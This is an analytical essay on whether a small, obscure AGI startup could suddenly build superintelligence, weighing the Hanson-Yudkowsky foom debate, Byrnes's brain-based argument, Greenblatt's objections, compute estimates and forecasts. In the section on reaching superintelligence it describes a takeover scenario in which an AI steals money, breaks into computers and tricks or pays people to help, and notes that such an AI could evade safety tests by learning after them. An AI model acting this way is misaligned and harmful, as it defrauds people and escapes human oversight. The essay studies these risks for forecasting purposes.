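AMI Labs raised about 20 times as much in one round as DeepMind had reportedly raised before its sale. SSI has raised 28 times as much as Vicarious did in twelve years. Keen raised $20 million, which is closer to the amounts earlier startups raised and twice what Marek Rosa put into GoodAI.

Staff numbers have not grown in the same way. Webmind employed 130 people at its peak, while SSI reportedly had about 20 in early 2025. Shortly afterward, investors valued SSI at $32 billion, or about $1.6 billion per person, compared with the $5 million to $10 million per person that Google paid for DeepMind. Investors are now paying mostly for the track records of a few researchers, and the startups spend far more on chips than their predecessors could.

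The new companies are also much closer to deep learning than earlier AGI startups were. In the early 2000s Cycorp, Novamente and Adaptive AI all worked without it, as Numenta did later with HTM. AMI, Ineffable and Oak Lab all train neural networks, and they object mainly to what the leading labs' networks learn from. Among active projects, VERSES and the Thousand Brains Project are further from deep learning. Being close to deep learning makes a success more plausible, since the new methods can use existing chips and software, but it also makes a success easier to copy. LeCun developed JEPA at Meta and Silver developed AlphaZero at DeepMind, and both companies still have people who know the work.

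### Which of them are unwatched

The richest companies are being watched. The British government owns part of Ineffable through its fund Sovereign AI, and Nvidia and Google know how many chips they supply. VERSES is listed on a stock exchange, so it has to publish accounts. In December 2023 it took out a full-page newspaper advertisement asking OpenAI to help it reach AGI. Ineffable was briefly obscure. Kahn found that an entrepreneur named Geordie Rose set it up in November 2025, and that Silver became a director only in January 2026. Within three more months it had a billion dollars, which brought it attention.

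SSI has kept its research almost completely private. AMI Labs and World Labs, another world-model company, will not discuss their product plans, and even a supplier of their training data knows little about what the data is for, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. This secrecy is meant to delay competitors, but it would also delay anyone looking for early signs of danger. A government that followed only funding news would know about all these companies but could still miss a breakthrough at any of them.

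Keen and Oak Lab have famous founders but small teams and modest computing needs, so a breakthrough there would leave fewer traces in chip orders. The description "unwatched" fits Sapient before it published its paper, and it fits Jolicoeur-Martineau and the two people who wrote AlexNot even better. All of them published their code, and ARC Prize examined HRM within about two months. A group of the same size that sought no investors, published nothing and entered no contest would be much harder to notice. The best estimate of how many such groups exist is still Fitzgerald's survey figure, a minimum of about six.

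## The argument that a small group could build superintelligence suddenly

An obscure group would be most dangerous if its method went from toy demonstrations to superintelligence before anyone else had time to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute once thought superintelligence would arrive roughly this way. The economist Robin Hanson thought it very unlikely, and he and Yudkowsky debated it on their shared blog in 2008. Few AI safety researchers now expect this, but in June 2025 Steven Byrnes revived the idea with a different argument, based on the human brain.

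### One project against a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the debate's blog posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" means a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's intelligence. A later critique, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, defines it as going from the abilities of one person to those of a civilisation in days or hours. In the live debate, Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team, much like the AGI startups of the time, combines some deep new insights with published research and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself.

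Yudkowsky explained the speed by comparing two ways of pushing a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes at a constant speed *m* covers a distance *y = m × t* in time *t*. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially, as *y = e^(m × t)*. Scientists have improved their tools enormously, but the brains they use to do so have stayed much the same. An AI that rewrote its own code would improve its ability to make further improvements.

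Such a loop can either fade out or keep growing. If 100 improvements make 90 more possible, which make 81 more possible, and so on, the process fades out after about 1,000 improvements. If the first 100 instead lead to 110, and those to 121, it continues until the AI runs into some other limit, such as its hardware. Yudkowsky therefore expected self-improvement to achieve either very little or a great deal.

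Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience in 1968. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his own team dramatically more productive. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

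Hanson saw the same pattern in the history of whole economies. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the industrial revolution but did not take over the world, because other places could copy its methods and it needed to trade with them. He expected ideas to leak between AI teams too, so that no team would get very far ahead of all the others combined. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI to grow more than twenty orders of magnitude more capable in about a week, which is at least 66 doublings. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before the critical point and then two to six orders of magnitude of rapid growth, with more to follow once the AI had advanced nanotechnology. He added that even a takeoff lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument.

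The dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence is. Hanson compared it to the thousands of little things that make New York a good city. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with one design and one function. He pointed out that a fairly small change in brains had let humans completely outdo chimpanzees. Hanson attributed that to culture and language, which let people accumulate what others had learned. He also sympathised with Doug Lenat's view that a program mainly needs knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the collection of statements in Lenat's Cyc missed the point, because he saw intelligence as the ability to learn, not a store of what has already been learned.

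Before the live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, with many more people undecided. Their views were closer than the debate format suggested, as Hanson agreed that the scenario was possible and was glad that someone was working on it.

Each of them was partly right about the next fifteen years. LLMs came from a general method of learning, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Lenat's. But they also needed enormous amounts of text and computing power, as Hanson would have expected, and large companies developed them in plain sight. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for ARC puzzles, replied to Byrnes at length in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks the huge investment in AI is about twice as likely if progress is gradual as if it is sudden.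 That is real evidence against the sudden view but far from a refutation, since someone who started at even odds should still give it about one chance in three.

Hanson's position also had a weakness, because he expected the first human-level AIs to be scanned copies of human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on people's ratings, took over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay that revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

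### How Byrnes's argument differs

Yudkowsky's scenario depended on an AI that rewrites itself, but *Foom & Doom 1* does not. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

*rate of improvement = effort spent on improvement / difficulty of improvement*

In *AI 2027*, takeoff is fast because AI systems do the research, so research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making progress. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once somebody has the right method, so a few people would be enough. He thinks an AI that was already excellent at AI research would also be excellent at nearly everything else, and that the dangerous step would already have happened by then.

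His argument has five premises:

1. People owe their general intelligence to a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out.
2. LLMs lack this method and will never reach superintelligence.
3. Training an AI with it would take something like one gaming graphics card.
4. Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research.
5. It would take 0 to 2 years on the calendar.

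### An undiscovered learning method

The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells. Byrnes regards it as a single learning method that starts out almost blank and is used for vision, language, movement and reasoning. The instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, which holds at most about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each) for the entire body. Evolution has also had little time to change the design since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brains that had evolved on the savannah. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program with anything like human abilities.

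The brain proves that some physical system can be generally intelligent on about 20 watts, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple. One commenter pointed out that the cortex's six layers, with their different cells and connections, leave room for six separate discoveries, or even twenty. Evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so developers who made the discoveries one at a time would probably get gradually better AIs. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

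There is also some doubt about how different the cortex is from existing networks. A commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, match it without clearly exceeding it. If such different designs give similar results, design may no longer be what limits AI. This is good evidence against expecting much from another way of processing text, but it has little bearing on Byrnes's method, because developers train all these networks in much the same way, on much the same data. A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suggested that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that LLMs lack the parts around it. In that case, AGI would be an LLM with additions, and the frontier labs would be the obvious candidates to build it.

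A more general objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they first become possible. He offers some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but these are weak comparisons because no large industry was spending billions of dollars a year to find them. His best example is the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved despite the promise of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. He doubts that billions of dollars would necessarily have been enough, and adds that a proof could be hard to find yet short and elegant.

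Seventeen months later, Alpöge proved it with Claude. The hypothesis had been open since 1859, so it remains a good example of a problem that went unsolved for generations despite talent and reward. It is less clear whether the answer is simple. The proof is enormously long, but computer-checked proofs are usually much longer than ordinary ones, and mathematicians may still find a short version. Claude's role is more awkward for Byrnes, because he had chosen the hypothesis to illustrate how a rich and determined field can miss an important idea, and a product of the dominant paradigm then helped to find the answer.

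### What language models lack

Byrnes does not argue for his belief that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, but he does explain what he thinks is missing. Like Silver and Sutton, he doubts that imitating people can take a program far beyond them. In his example, if Bob says something that Alice does not understand, she will probably say "huh?", whereas an LLM trained on Bob's words becomes more likely to repeat them in the same situation. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar although they had none to copy, and Byrnes thinks an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not do the same.

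A commenter cited a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simple agents in a shared environment developed their own signals with interpretable meanings. Byrnes answered that those agents were not LLMs and did not learn by imitation. He is right, but the experiment still shows that the ability he has in mind does not require a mysterious new kind of network. Frontier labs already follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model can discover solutions that nobody wrote down, though Byrnes does not expect this to be enough.

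Hardly any person could pass Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company, as a reader objected, but he chose it to show how much more capable AI could become than the best models of 2025. No model has passed it. In November 2026, METR reported that public models completed half of its tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27, so if the trend continued, models would reach tasks of that length in under two years.

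This may overestimate how quickly models will learn to run a company. METR's longest tasks had answers that a computer could check. Running a business depends much more on judgement, and the results of a decision may not be clear for years. Still, Byrnes predicted in 2025 that LLMs would remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and that prediction looks much weaker after the events of 2026. If he is wrong about this, a sudden takeoff could still happen, but a small group with a new method would be less likely to cause it.

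### Training on one graphics card

Simple arithmetic can test the argument's guess about hardware. A fast gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 8 × 10²⁰ in three months. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the computation of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, or 10¹⁵ per second for about ten years. By that estimate, the card would do only about 1/400 of the necessary computation in three months.

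Byrnes's figures are less extreme than "one gaming card" suggests. He expects training to take a thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The table compares these amounts, assuming that an H100, a common data-centre chip, is ten times as fast as the gaming card and that all chips run at full speed.

| Amount of computation | FLOP | Time on one gaming card | Time on ten H100s |
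|---|---|---|---|
| One card for three months | 8 × 10²⁰ | 3 months | 22 hours |
| Byrnes: a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 6 years | 3 weeks |
| A human lifetime, by the commenter's estimate | 3 × 10²³ | 95 years | 11 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 years | 63 years |

In a footnote, Byrnes says that training on one card might take many months and that researchers would more likely use about ten H100s. He expects training to adult human level to take a couple of weeks. According to the table, ten H100s could perform his thousandth of GPT-4's training compute in about three weeks. So his view is consistent if one card is enough to run a human-level AI, but training it in a reasonable time takes the equivalent of about a hundred cards.

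Even that may be much too low. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells, while a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can store about 3 × 10¹⁰ one-byte numbers. A program that stored one such number for each connection would need some 3,000 cards for storage alone. Byrnes has to assume that a computer can do the brain's work without copying it so closely. This is plausible, since aeroplanes fly without copying feathers, but nobody can know until someone understands the method. Another commenter argued that a brain-like network would spend most of its time moving data rather than calculating. He estimated that matching the brain's data movement would take 5,000 chips, but he got the number from an OpenAI model and had not checked it.

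A human lifetime might also be the wrong measure, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the learning method each child inherits. The commenter who supplied the lifetime figure gives this some weight but thinks evolution was extremely wasteful. Researchers who had to search for the method would certainly need more than one training run.

The argument does not depend on a single card. The same commenter estimated that a lifetime's worth of computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A hundred full-length runs would have cost $20 million at the 2025 price, as much as Keen Technologies raised in 2022. A well-funded startup could therefore afford to train such an AI even if Byrnes were wrong about the hardware by a factor of a hundred.

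### Crude versions first

Greenblatt's main objection is that people usually get a bad version of a technology before they get a good one. The first AI of Byrnes's kind might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top human experts and beat them at some tasks. By the figures above, that is 3 × 10²⁶ operations and would cost about $200 million, so the first useful version would be built in a large company's data centre. If the method then improved sixfold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for today's models, it would match the brain's efficiency in just under four years. Greenblatt expects someone with a far bigger cluster to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

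Byrnes replies that researchers will make the method efficient while it is still a toy, because nobody would run a program for a year if a few months of work could make it many times faster. This is a sensible account of how researchers behave, and some are already trying to run brain-like algorithms efficiently on ordinary chips. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the best improvements to language models since 2012 helped little in small experiments and a great deal in large ones. If the new method is similar, researchers would not be able to tell from toy models which changes mattered.

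Imitation could also make progress more gradual, because, as Greenblatt points out, developers can combine almost any method with imitation of human data. People learn a great deal from each other, and an early brain-like AI with an internet's worth of examples might become useful well before it could match a person without that help. Byrnes thinks that forcing one person to repeat whatever another says would hinder her understanding, though being able to predict what the other would say helps. He expects that adding imitation would produce something no better than an LLM. He would not count that as progress towards superintelligence, because his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years starts only when the new method does impressive things that LLMs cannot.

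He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played fairly well until a better method surpassed them. Greenblatt used the same comparison to argue against a sudden breakthrough by a small group. He said it implies that LLMs would already be doing much of the world's work when the new method arrived, and that the new method would need a year or two and vast computing resources to surpass them.

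### From human level to superintelligence

Thirty person-years is not much research. Ten people could do it in three years. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, and *AI 2027* estimates that the equivalent progress with LLMs would take millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks that nearly all the difficulty comes earlier. A system that learns from scratch has to develop language and original thought, and he cannot think of any later obstacle that it would not already have met. After that, developers could give the AI a larger network, run it faster, or make copies that pool what they learn. Developers who got stuck on a detail could look it up in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

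He also says that anyone who expects gradual progress needs to name something that would let the AI become impressive but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt suggests the slow work of making the method efficient. He adds that a simple idea can take a long time to perfect. A thirty-page guide could explain most of what makes a modern LLM work, but researchers needed years to find out what to put in it.

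Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt thinks that a single run makes progress look faster than it is. He measures skill in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities vary; about one person in 40 is more than two standard deviations above average. He estimates that AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled player, at two standard deviations, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5.

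For AI in general, he expects slower progress, of about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation around the level of top human experts. The factor for the same gap is then:

*10^((7.5 − 2) / 1.2) ≈ 40,000*

If an AI at the level of a skilled person took 2 × 10²² operations to train, a strongly superhuman one would take about 8 × 10²⁶, or 40 times as many as GPT-4. A small group could build the first but be unable to afford the second. But Greenblatt also thinks it possible, though unlikely, that each tenfold increase in training compute will bring a gain of 4 to 6 standard deviations. The superhuman AI would then take only about 8 to 24 times as much compute as the human-level one, and a group that built the first with ten H100s could build the second with 240.

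The dispute about speed therefore depends heavily on one number that nobody can measure yet. Greenblatt bases his estimate partly on measurements of LLMs, which Byrnes considers irrelevant to a different method. Byrnes may be right, but that leaves him with little evidence for his own estimate apart from the brain and a few game-playing programs. Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with few chips goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks.

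Byrnes's upper limit of two years is less extreme, but he does not rule out that a single training run could go all the way to superintelligence. He also expects nobody to release the AI before then, because a project that needs few chips has little reason to earn money quickly, and an engineer who could prepare a product could make the AI much better instead. Outsiders would then have no weaker product to learn from. Safety tests would also be less informative, because the AI would keep learning. It might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later.

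A very intelligent AI might not be powerful at once. One reader argued that it would depend on power stations and chip factories that only people can keep running, and that replacing them would take at least a year. Byrnes answered with a scenario in which an AI starts with a solar panel, one chip and two remotely controlled robots, and slowly scavenges parts for more. The reader accepted that this could work, but only slowly and painfully. Byrnes expects the AI to take an easier route, stealing money, breaking into computers and getting people to help by paying or tricking them. If he is wrong about that, people might have months or years to respond after such an AI was built.

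### Whether a small group could stay ahead

Frontier labs have thousands of times more chips than a startup, so a small group would need to build superintelligence before the labs copied its method. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the labs will not risk a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep improving. He offers this as a reason to expect steady progress, but it also leaves room for outsiders, because the companies best able to test an unusual method have little reason to do so. Byrnes makes a similar point about attention, comparing the future method to probabilistic programming today, which has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but which most people in AI ignore.

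How long it would take to copy the group's work would depend on what the group had published. Hanson's point about leaks is strong here, because Byrnes expects the important work to come from researchers who post small experiments online, where anyone at a frontier lab can read them. After Sapient released its tiny puzzle-solving model in 2025, outsiders tested it and replaced it with a smaller and better one within months. If the last stage of Byrnes's scenario took two years and happened in public, the labs would very probably catch up with the inventors and overtake them.

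In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky gave a more plausible account of how a small team might keep its lead. It might have five crucial insights of its own and take another ten from companies that had published them without realising their importance. A small team could well keep five ideas secret for a few months, and SSI has kept much more than that secret for over two years. This account works only if the last few ideas make a very large difference, which brings the argument back to whether intelligence is more like a car or a city.

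AI systems may also find the new method before any person does. In 2025, Byrnes did not expect LLMs to become independent researchers, and he did not think it would matter much if they did, since a dangerous new method would be dangerous whoever found it. His second point still holds, but the first is much harder to defend now that an LLM has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs suit LLMs unusually well because a computer can check them at once, while a new learning method needs long experiments and good judgement about which to run. But if models do learn to invent methods, the frontier labs will have the most capable models first and the most chips to run them on.

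Small groups would benefit too, because they can rent public models that are often only months behind. Byrnes's 30 person-years would include a lot of programming and routine experiments, which models already do well. With their help, three people might do in a year what would otherwise take ten people three years. So LLM progress makes a small group less likely to be the first to find a better method, but also reduces the time and money such a group would need to develop one.

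## How likely forecasters think it is

In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt gave probabilities for several kinds of surprise, each with conditions that matter as much as the number.

| Event | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks | No larger, better-funded group has built powerful AI first, and other groups are not deliberately holding back for a sustained period, for example because of regulation | about 3% |
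| A new paradigm or a burst of algorithmic progress causes a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress | Before AI can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
| The same kind of jump | At any time before extremely powerful superintelligence | about 20% |
| LLMs scale to AGI, or to full automation of AI research, as the main paradigm (reinforcement learning on top of an LLM counts) | AGI arrives before 2035 | about 65% |

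Greenblatt reached these figures by judgement rather than a formula, based partly on his expectation that crude versions of a technology come first. He described the 3% as his own current view, and not a very stable one. His forecast would be slightly higher, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

Greenblatt's 3% covers only some of the scenarios that worry Byrnes. It excludes a team with 100 chips, and it excludes a system that takes three months to improve, while Byrnes allows up to two years for the last stage. Anyone who accepts the 3% should therefore give a higher probability to a dangerous surprise from a small group in general.

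For the second event, Greenblatt equates two years of progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. He thinks each tenfold increase currently adds roughly one standard deviation of human ability. A 400-fold increase would then add about 2.6 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average person and the best of 200 people.

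Even the transformer did not cause a jump like that. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so that advantage appeared gradually as companies trained larger models over several years.

The 3% and 10% estimates are an odd combination. Almost any case of the first event would also be a case of the second, so taken literally, about three in ten sudden jumps before automated research would come from a tiny team and take less than two weeks. That is a large share for something Greenblatt considers very unlikely. A more plausible explanation is that nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance on a question like this.

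Predicting a new paradigm is quite different from predicting a surprise from a small group, as Greenblatt's views on LLMs show. He put the chance that developers will reach superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs at only about 30%, and was even less sure of that number than of the 65%. So he thinks something beyond LLMs will probably be necessary in the end, but much of that probability comes from futures where LLMs have already automated AI research and can look for the next method themselves.

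He made these estimates before the 2026 results, which should raise the 65%. If, for illustration, those results were twice as likely in a world where LLMs are the main route to AGI as in one where they are not, the odds would go from 65:35 to 130:35, or 79%. Another commenter wanted to replace 2035 with 2030 or 2032, because growth in computing power and easily available text should slow by then. If LLMs had not automated AI research by that date, he would consider that strong evidence that AGI needs a new paradigm.

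### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander used a much simpler method on Astral Codex Ten. He applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably keep lasting. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the law suggests nine more years until an equally revolutionary method replaces them. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, which suggests 16 more.

Alexander does not write out the formula, but it takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that a paradigm has lasted *t* years and will last *T* years in total, and that the present is no more likely to fall early in its life than late. The fraction *t/T* is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The paradigm will last at least *x* more years if *T* is greater than *t + x*, which is the same as saying that *t/T* is less than *t/(t + x)*. Therefore:

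*P(no successor for x more years) = t / (t + x)*

This probability falls to one half when *x* equals *t*. It falls to three quarters when *x* is a third of *t*, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years for transformers and within about five for deep learning. The table also applies the rule to neural networks as a whole, which Alexander did not do, and takes their age as 70 years.

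| What a new method would replace | Age in 2026 | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 years | 25% | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 16% | 24% | 38% | 56% |
| Neural networks | about 70 years | 4% | 7% | 13% | 22% |

By this rule, more radical departures will probably take longer to arrive. A method like AXIOM, which has no neural network, belongs in the last row, and LeCun's JEPA belongs in the first.

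Alexander is arguing against people who say AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Even if it does need one, he says, they should give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about when those who believe in LLMs expect AGI. He thinks the paradigm will probably arrive sooner than the law predicts. New discoveries usually get harder to make, but fields also attract more researchers, and the two effects tend to cancel out. In AI, however, the number of researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI systems will increasingly help them.

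There are good reasons to doubt the law here. It depends on 2026 being a random moment in the life of the transformer, but people ask about successors at particular moments, such as when a method has attracted enormous investment and its weaknesses are well known. The result also depends on the starting date. The median is four years if we count from the chatbots of 2022 and two if we count from the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. At the start of 2010, when multi-layer networks were 43 years old, the law would have put the chance of a successor within the year at about 2%, but Alexander dates modern deep learning to that year.

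The growing number of researchers may also help less than he expects. Hooker describes how success attracts support, so most of the newcomers may be working on LLMs. If so, the search for alternatives could be growing much more slowly than the field.

The law predicts when an important method will appear, but not who will find it or whether it will lead to AGI. The transformer, the chatbot and step-by-step reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. So even if there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years, the chance that it comes from an unknown group could be very small.

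### What researchers believed in early 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

The whole survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, with slightly more than 55% choosing reasoning, for example, and 31% choosing AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. The sampling error would be five to seven percentage points, but the larger problem is that people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely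 to choose the topic.

The 76% is the share of respondents who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not a probability. If they gave scaling a 25% chance on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the average for the whole group would be about 36%, which is far from a confident rejection.

The question also left open what else AGI would need. Respondents could answer "unlikely" whether they expected OpenAI to add a better memory to an LLM or a tiny startup to build a brain-like AI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses of existing systems described in the report, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past events. Developers might fix some of these with additions to LLMs, so the survey somewhat supports the claim that AGI needs new ideas but hardly supports the claim that an outsider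 will have them.

The society published the survey in March 2025, so the answers predate the AI advances of 2026. Of the researchers who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic methods, such as formal logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in an AI that reasons as well as people. They could have given that answer because they had a low opinion of LLMs or because they thought LLMs and symbolic methods work well together.

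### What forecasting sites ask

Forecasting questions are useful because they get a definite answer by a fixed date, but most of the available ones are about neural network design. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), written by will_aldred and elifland, asks whether transformers will still lead most language tests on 1 January 2027. The combined forecast for "yes" was 72% in October 2024, 90% in February 2025 and 98% in October 2025. The number of Metaculus users forecasting on the question rose only from 13 to 19 over that period.

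Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a very different answer to a similar question. *Is attention all you need?* copies a bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush about whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead most language tasks on the same date. Traders put the chance at 64% in April 2026. One had stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to largely give up looking for new network designs and work on reinforcement learning instead. The wording may explain part of the gap between the two sites, since a network that mixes attention with Mamba's compact memory might or might not count as transformer-like. Still, a difference of 34 percentage points on nearly the same question is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

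Manifold's market *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15%, with only six traders. The question covers vision and several other fields as well as language.

None of these questions measures the risk of a dark-horse paradigm. The transformer could lose its lead to Mamba's design, which is part of the same dominant paradigm. A secret project might also build a powerful new kind of AI while transformers still led every public test.

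Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Altman's bet has no date or probability, but it makes OpenAI less likely to ignore such a design, as an incumbent would have to in Byrnes's story.

### A base rate from earlier projects

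Past AGI projects provide a rough check on these opinions. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed 72 projects in 2020 but did not classify them by method. About ten relied mainly on deep learning, including DeepMind, OpenAI, GoodAI and NNAISENSE, which leaves at most 62 that did not. None of those had produced AGI by December 2026.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. It begins by treating every possible success rate *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, each rate gets a weight proportional to *(1 − p)ⁿ*, because a high rate would have made so many failures unlikely. The weighted average of *p* is then:

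*P(the next project succeeds) = (0 + 1) / (n + 2) = 1 / 64 ≈ 1.6%*

This is a chance per project, not per year, and it is almost certainly too high. The same rule gives an even chance of at least one success among the next 63 similar projects. Few people who looked through the list, which includes several one-person hobbies, would believe that. The estimate is too high because the rule starts from the assumption that a project of this kind is as likely to have a 90% chance of success as a 1% chance.

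The rule gives an even stranger result for the ten deep-learning projects. None of them had clearly produced AGI either, so the rule would give each new one a 1/12 chance, or about 8%. That is five times the figure for the other methods, only because there were fewer deep-learning projects.

The 62 failures are also far from independent, because the projects belonged to the same period, many shared staff or ideas, and most had little money. If they count as only ten independent trials, the estimate for the next project again rises to about 8%, even though the projects are no more promising than before. With so little evidence, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption.

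It is unclear which projects to count. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project are on the list, but they simulate brains largely for neuroscience and medicine. Adding the 39 groups that said they focused on AGI but were not visibly working on it would lower the estimate to about 1%. A count of zero successes also requires a judgement, because some developers have claimed success. In 2016 the American company Kimera announced "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology", a personal assistant that people compared to Apple's Siri. Another company, Intelligent Artifacts, said it had built a true AGI.

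Some failures are clearer because the developers had set dates. Pei Wang suggested in 2011 that NARS might reach human-level AI by 2021, and the company ORBAI aimed for AGI by 2025. Other projects are still running and may yet succeed.

Most of these projects had little computing power, so their failures are weak evidence about methods that need a lot of it. The failures are stronger evidence against the kind of method Byrnes has in mind, since many of the projects could have afforded the few chips it would need. But they show only that such a method is not easy to find, which Byrnes already believes. Fitzgerald and colleagues gave no probability, but warned that the first AGI might come from "a small, underfunded group that just happens to get lucky".

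### Multiplying the separate claims

Another way to estimate the risk is to break the scenario of a surprise from a small group into five claims, then multiply together the probability of each claim given the ones before it. The percentages below are invented for illustration, with one set for a sceptic and one for someone who takes the danger seriously.

| Claim, given the ones above it | Sceptic | Running total | Worried | Running total |
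|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different paradigm reaches transformative AI first | 15% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone outside the frontier labs finds it | 20% | 3% | 50% | 25% |
| It needs little training compute | 20% | 0.6% | 60% | 15% |
| It goes from unimpressive to transformative quickly | 25% | 0.15% | 60% | 9% |
| Its builders are unprepared on safety | 70% | 0.1% | 80% | 7% |

The totals differ by a factor of about 70, although neither column contains an extreme number. No single disagreement explains the gap. If the sceptic changed only the first claim, to the worried person's 50%, the sceptic's total would rise from about 0.1% to 0.35%. Greenblatt's 3% is best compared with the totals after four claims, since he did not include the builders' preparation. It lies between the sceptic's 0.15% and the worried person's 9%, though his conditions are stricter than those in the table.

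The first number has more evidence behind it than the others. If AGI comes before 2035, Greenblatt's 65% for LLMs leaves 35% for other routes, and the results of 2026 are a reason to go lower. The AAAI survey is a reason not to go too low, but by now a weak one. The second and third numbers rest mostly on a few historical cases and on guesses about how the brain works.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. Splitting a story into more claims tends to make it look less likely, especially if people forget that one claim being true makes the others more likely. Someone who estimated each claim separately and then multiplied the estimates would get a probability that is too low.

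One bad input can spoil this kind of forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined many estimates into a model that put transformative AI around 2050, which now looks much too late. Alexander later mainly blamed the estimate of algorithmic progress, which came from the only study available at the time. Others suspect that social pressure influenced the result, and that Cotra would have offset a different estimate by adjusting something else to keep the date respectable. Either problem could affect the table above, because every input is a guess and whoever fills in a column can easily see what total the guesses will produce.

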